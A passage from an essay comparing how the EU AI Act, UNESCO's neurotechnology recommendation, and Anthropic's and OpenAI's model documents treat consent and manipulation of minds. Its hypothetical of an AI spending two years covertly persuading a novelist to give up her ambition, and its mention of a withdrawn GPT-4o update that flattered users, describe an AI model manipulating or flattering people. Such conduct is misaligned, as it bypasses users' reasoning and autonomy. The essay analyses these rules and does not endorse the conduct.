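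A consent veto would have allowed the increase, and Ammann's test probably would have too, because the patient had asked for it and the doctors could turn the current down again. One reason to refuse is that medicine treats illness and he was no longer asking for treatment. A second reason, which applies equally to an AI, is that the current was already affecting his mood when he made the request. That reason cannot be decisive on its own, because then no patient with an implant could ever ask for a change in the settings, but it is a good reason to wait and ask again.

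### What the written rules require

Four documents now set rules for influence on minds: the European Union's AI Act, a 2025 UNESCO recommendation, and the texts in which the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each describe how their models should behave. Only the UNESCO recommendation makes consent a general requirement.

| Document | Role of consent | An unrequested lift in mood that does no harm |
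|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Absent from the ban, and one factor in the exception for medical treatment | Outside the ban |
| UNESCO recommendation | Required, though some uses remain objectionable even with it | Contrary to the recommendation |
| Anthropic's constitution | One factor among several | Contrary to it if the influence bypasses the person's reasoning |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Absent from the rule on steering users | Contrary to it if the model is pursuing an aim of its own |

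Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, in *Chapter II*, is the only one of these rules with the force of law, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: (1) someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; (2) the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; (3) the objective or effect of these techniques is to materially distort people's behaviour; and (4) this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

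The distortion must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. Later drafts added manipulation and deception, harm to groups, and cases in which the distortion is an unintended effect. An AI company therefore cannot escape the ban by showing that the manipulation was unintended.

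The European Commission's *Recital 29* page gives the Act's explanation of the ban. According to the recital, brain interfaces and virtual reality could make manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli that reach a person. Harm may also accumulate over time, which matters for slow persuasion. The ban should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent" of the patient or a legal representative. Lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

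The novelist's treatment for depression falls under the medical exception. The two years of persuasion might be illegal if a court found the AI's silence about its aim deceptive and the loss of her ambition a significant harm, but both points would be hard to prove. The ban does not cover a harmless adjustment of the implant, although medical and criminal law might. A permanent alteration that left her happy with bad novels would be the hardest case, because the article does not define harm precisely enough to settle whether losing a goal is a significant harm to someone who no longer misses it.

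The draft of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 gave consent a clearer role than the final version does. It exempted subliminal techniques used for approved therapeutic purposes with the person's "specific informed consent". Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), who quote this text in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, feared that a company could escape the ban just by writing a therapeutic purpose into its terms of service, and they called for a licensing system. The final version includes the exception only in the recital and ties it to medical law and standards, which makes such evasion harder.

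They also objected that the article protects behaviour and not preferences. An AI might change what someone wants now but affect what she does only years later, when nobody would connect the two. The final text still refers to behaviour. The recital's mention of accumulated harm covers part of this gap, but only where there is eventually an identifiable harmful decision. On 4 February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). They interpret the conditions one by one but do not bind the courts.

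UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system, and it does not bind governments. It calls for free and informed consent and for the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought. It also advises against non-therapeutic uses on children, whose brains are still developing, and warns about employers who monitor their workers' brains. Consent may mean little in both cases, because a child cannot fully judge the risk and an employee may be afraid to refuse. Of the four documents, it comes closest to the practice of the doctors who treat depression, who consider consent necessary but not always enough.

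Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models defines manipulation by the method used. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, the constitution says, something has probably gone wrong. The AI that persuaded the novelist would fail this test, because its method depended on her not knowing its aim.

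In the constitution, consent is mainly one factor in weighing harm, for instance whether a risk falls only on people who have accepted it. The short list of absolute prohibitions includes helping to build weapons of mass destruction but not ordinary manipulation. Anthropic wants Claude's honesty to be nearly as firm as those prohibitions but leaves the rest to the model's judgement, which is more flexible than a veto and harder for outsiders to check.

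OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by concealing or selectively emphasising relevant facts. This rule covers much of what could go wrong in two years of conversation. But it concerns the model's own agenda, so an AI that sincerely aimed at the novelist's happiness might not seem to break it. Other parts of the document, including a commitment not to let the models undermine human autonomy, would have to cover that case.

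Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, which training may not produce. The Model Spec already prohibited models from flattering users in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for flattering them.
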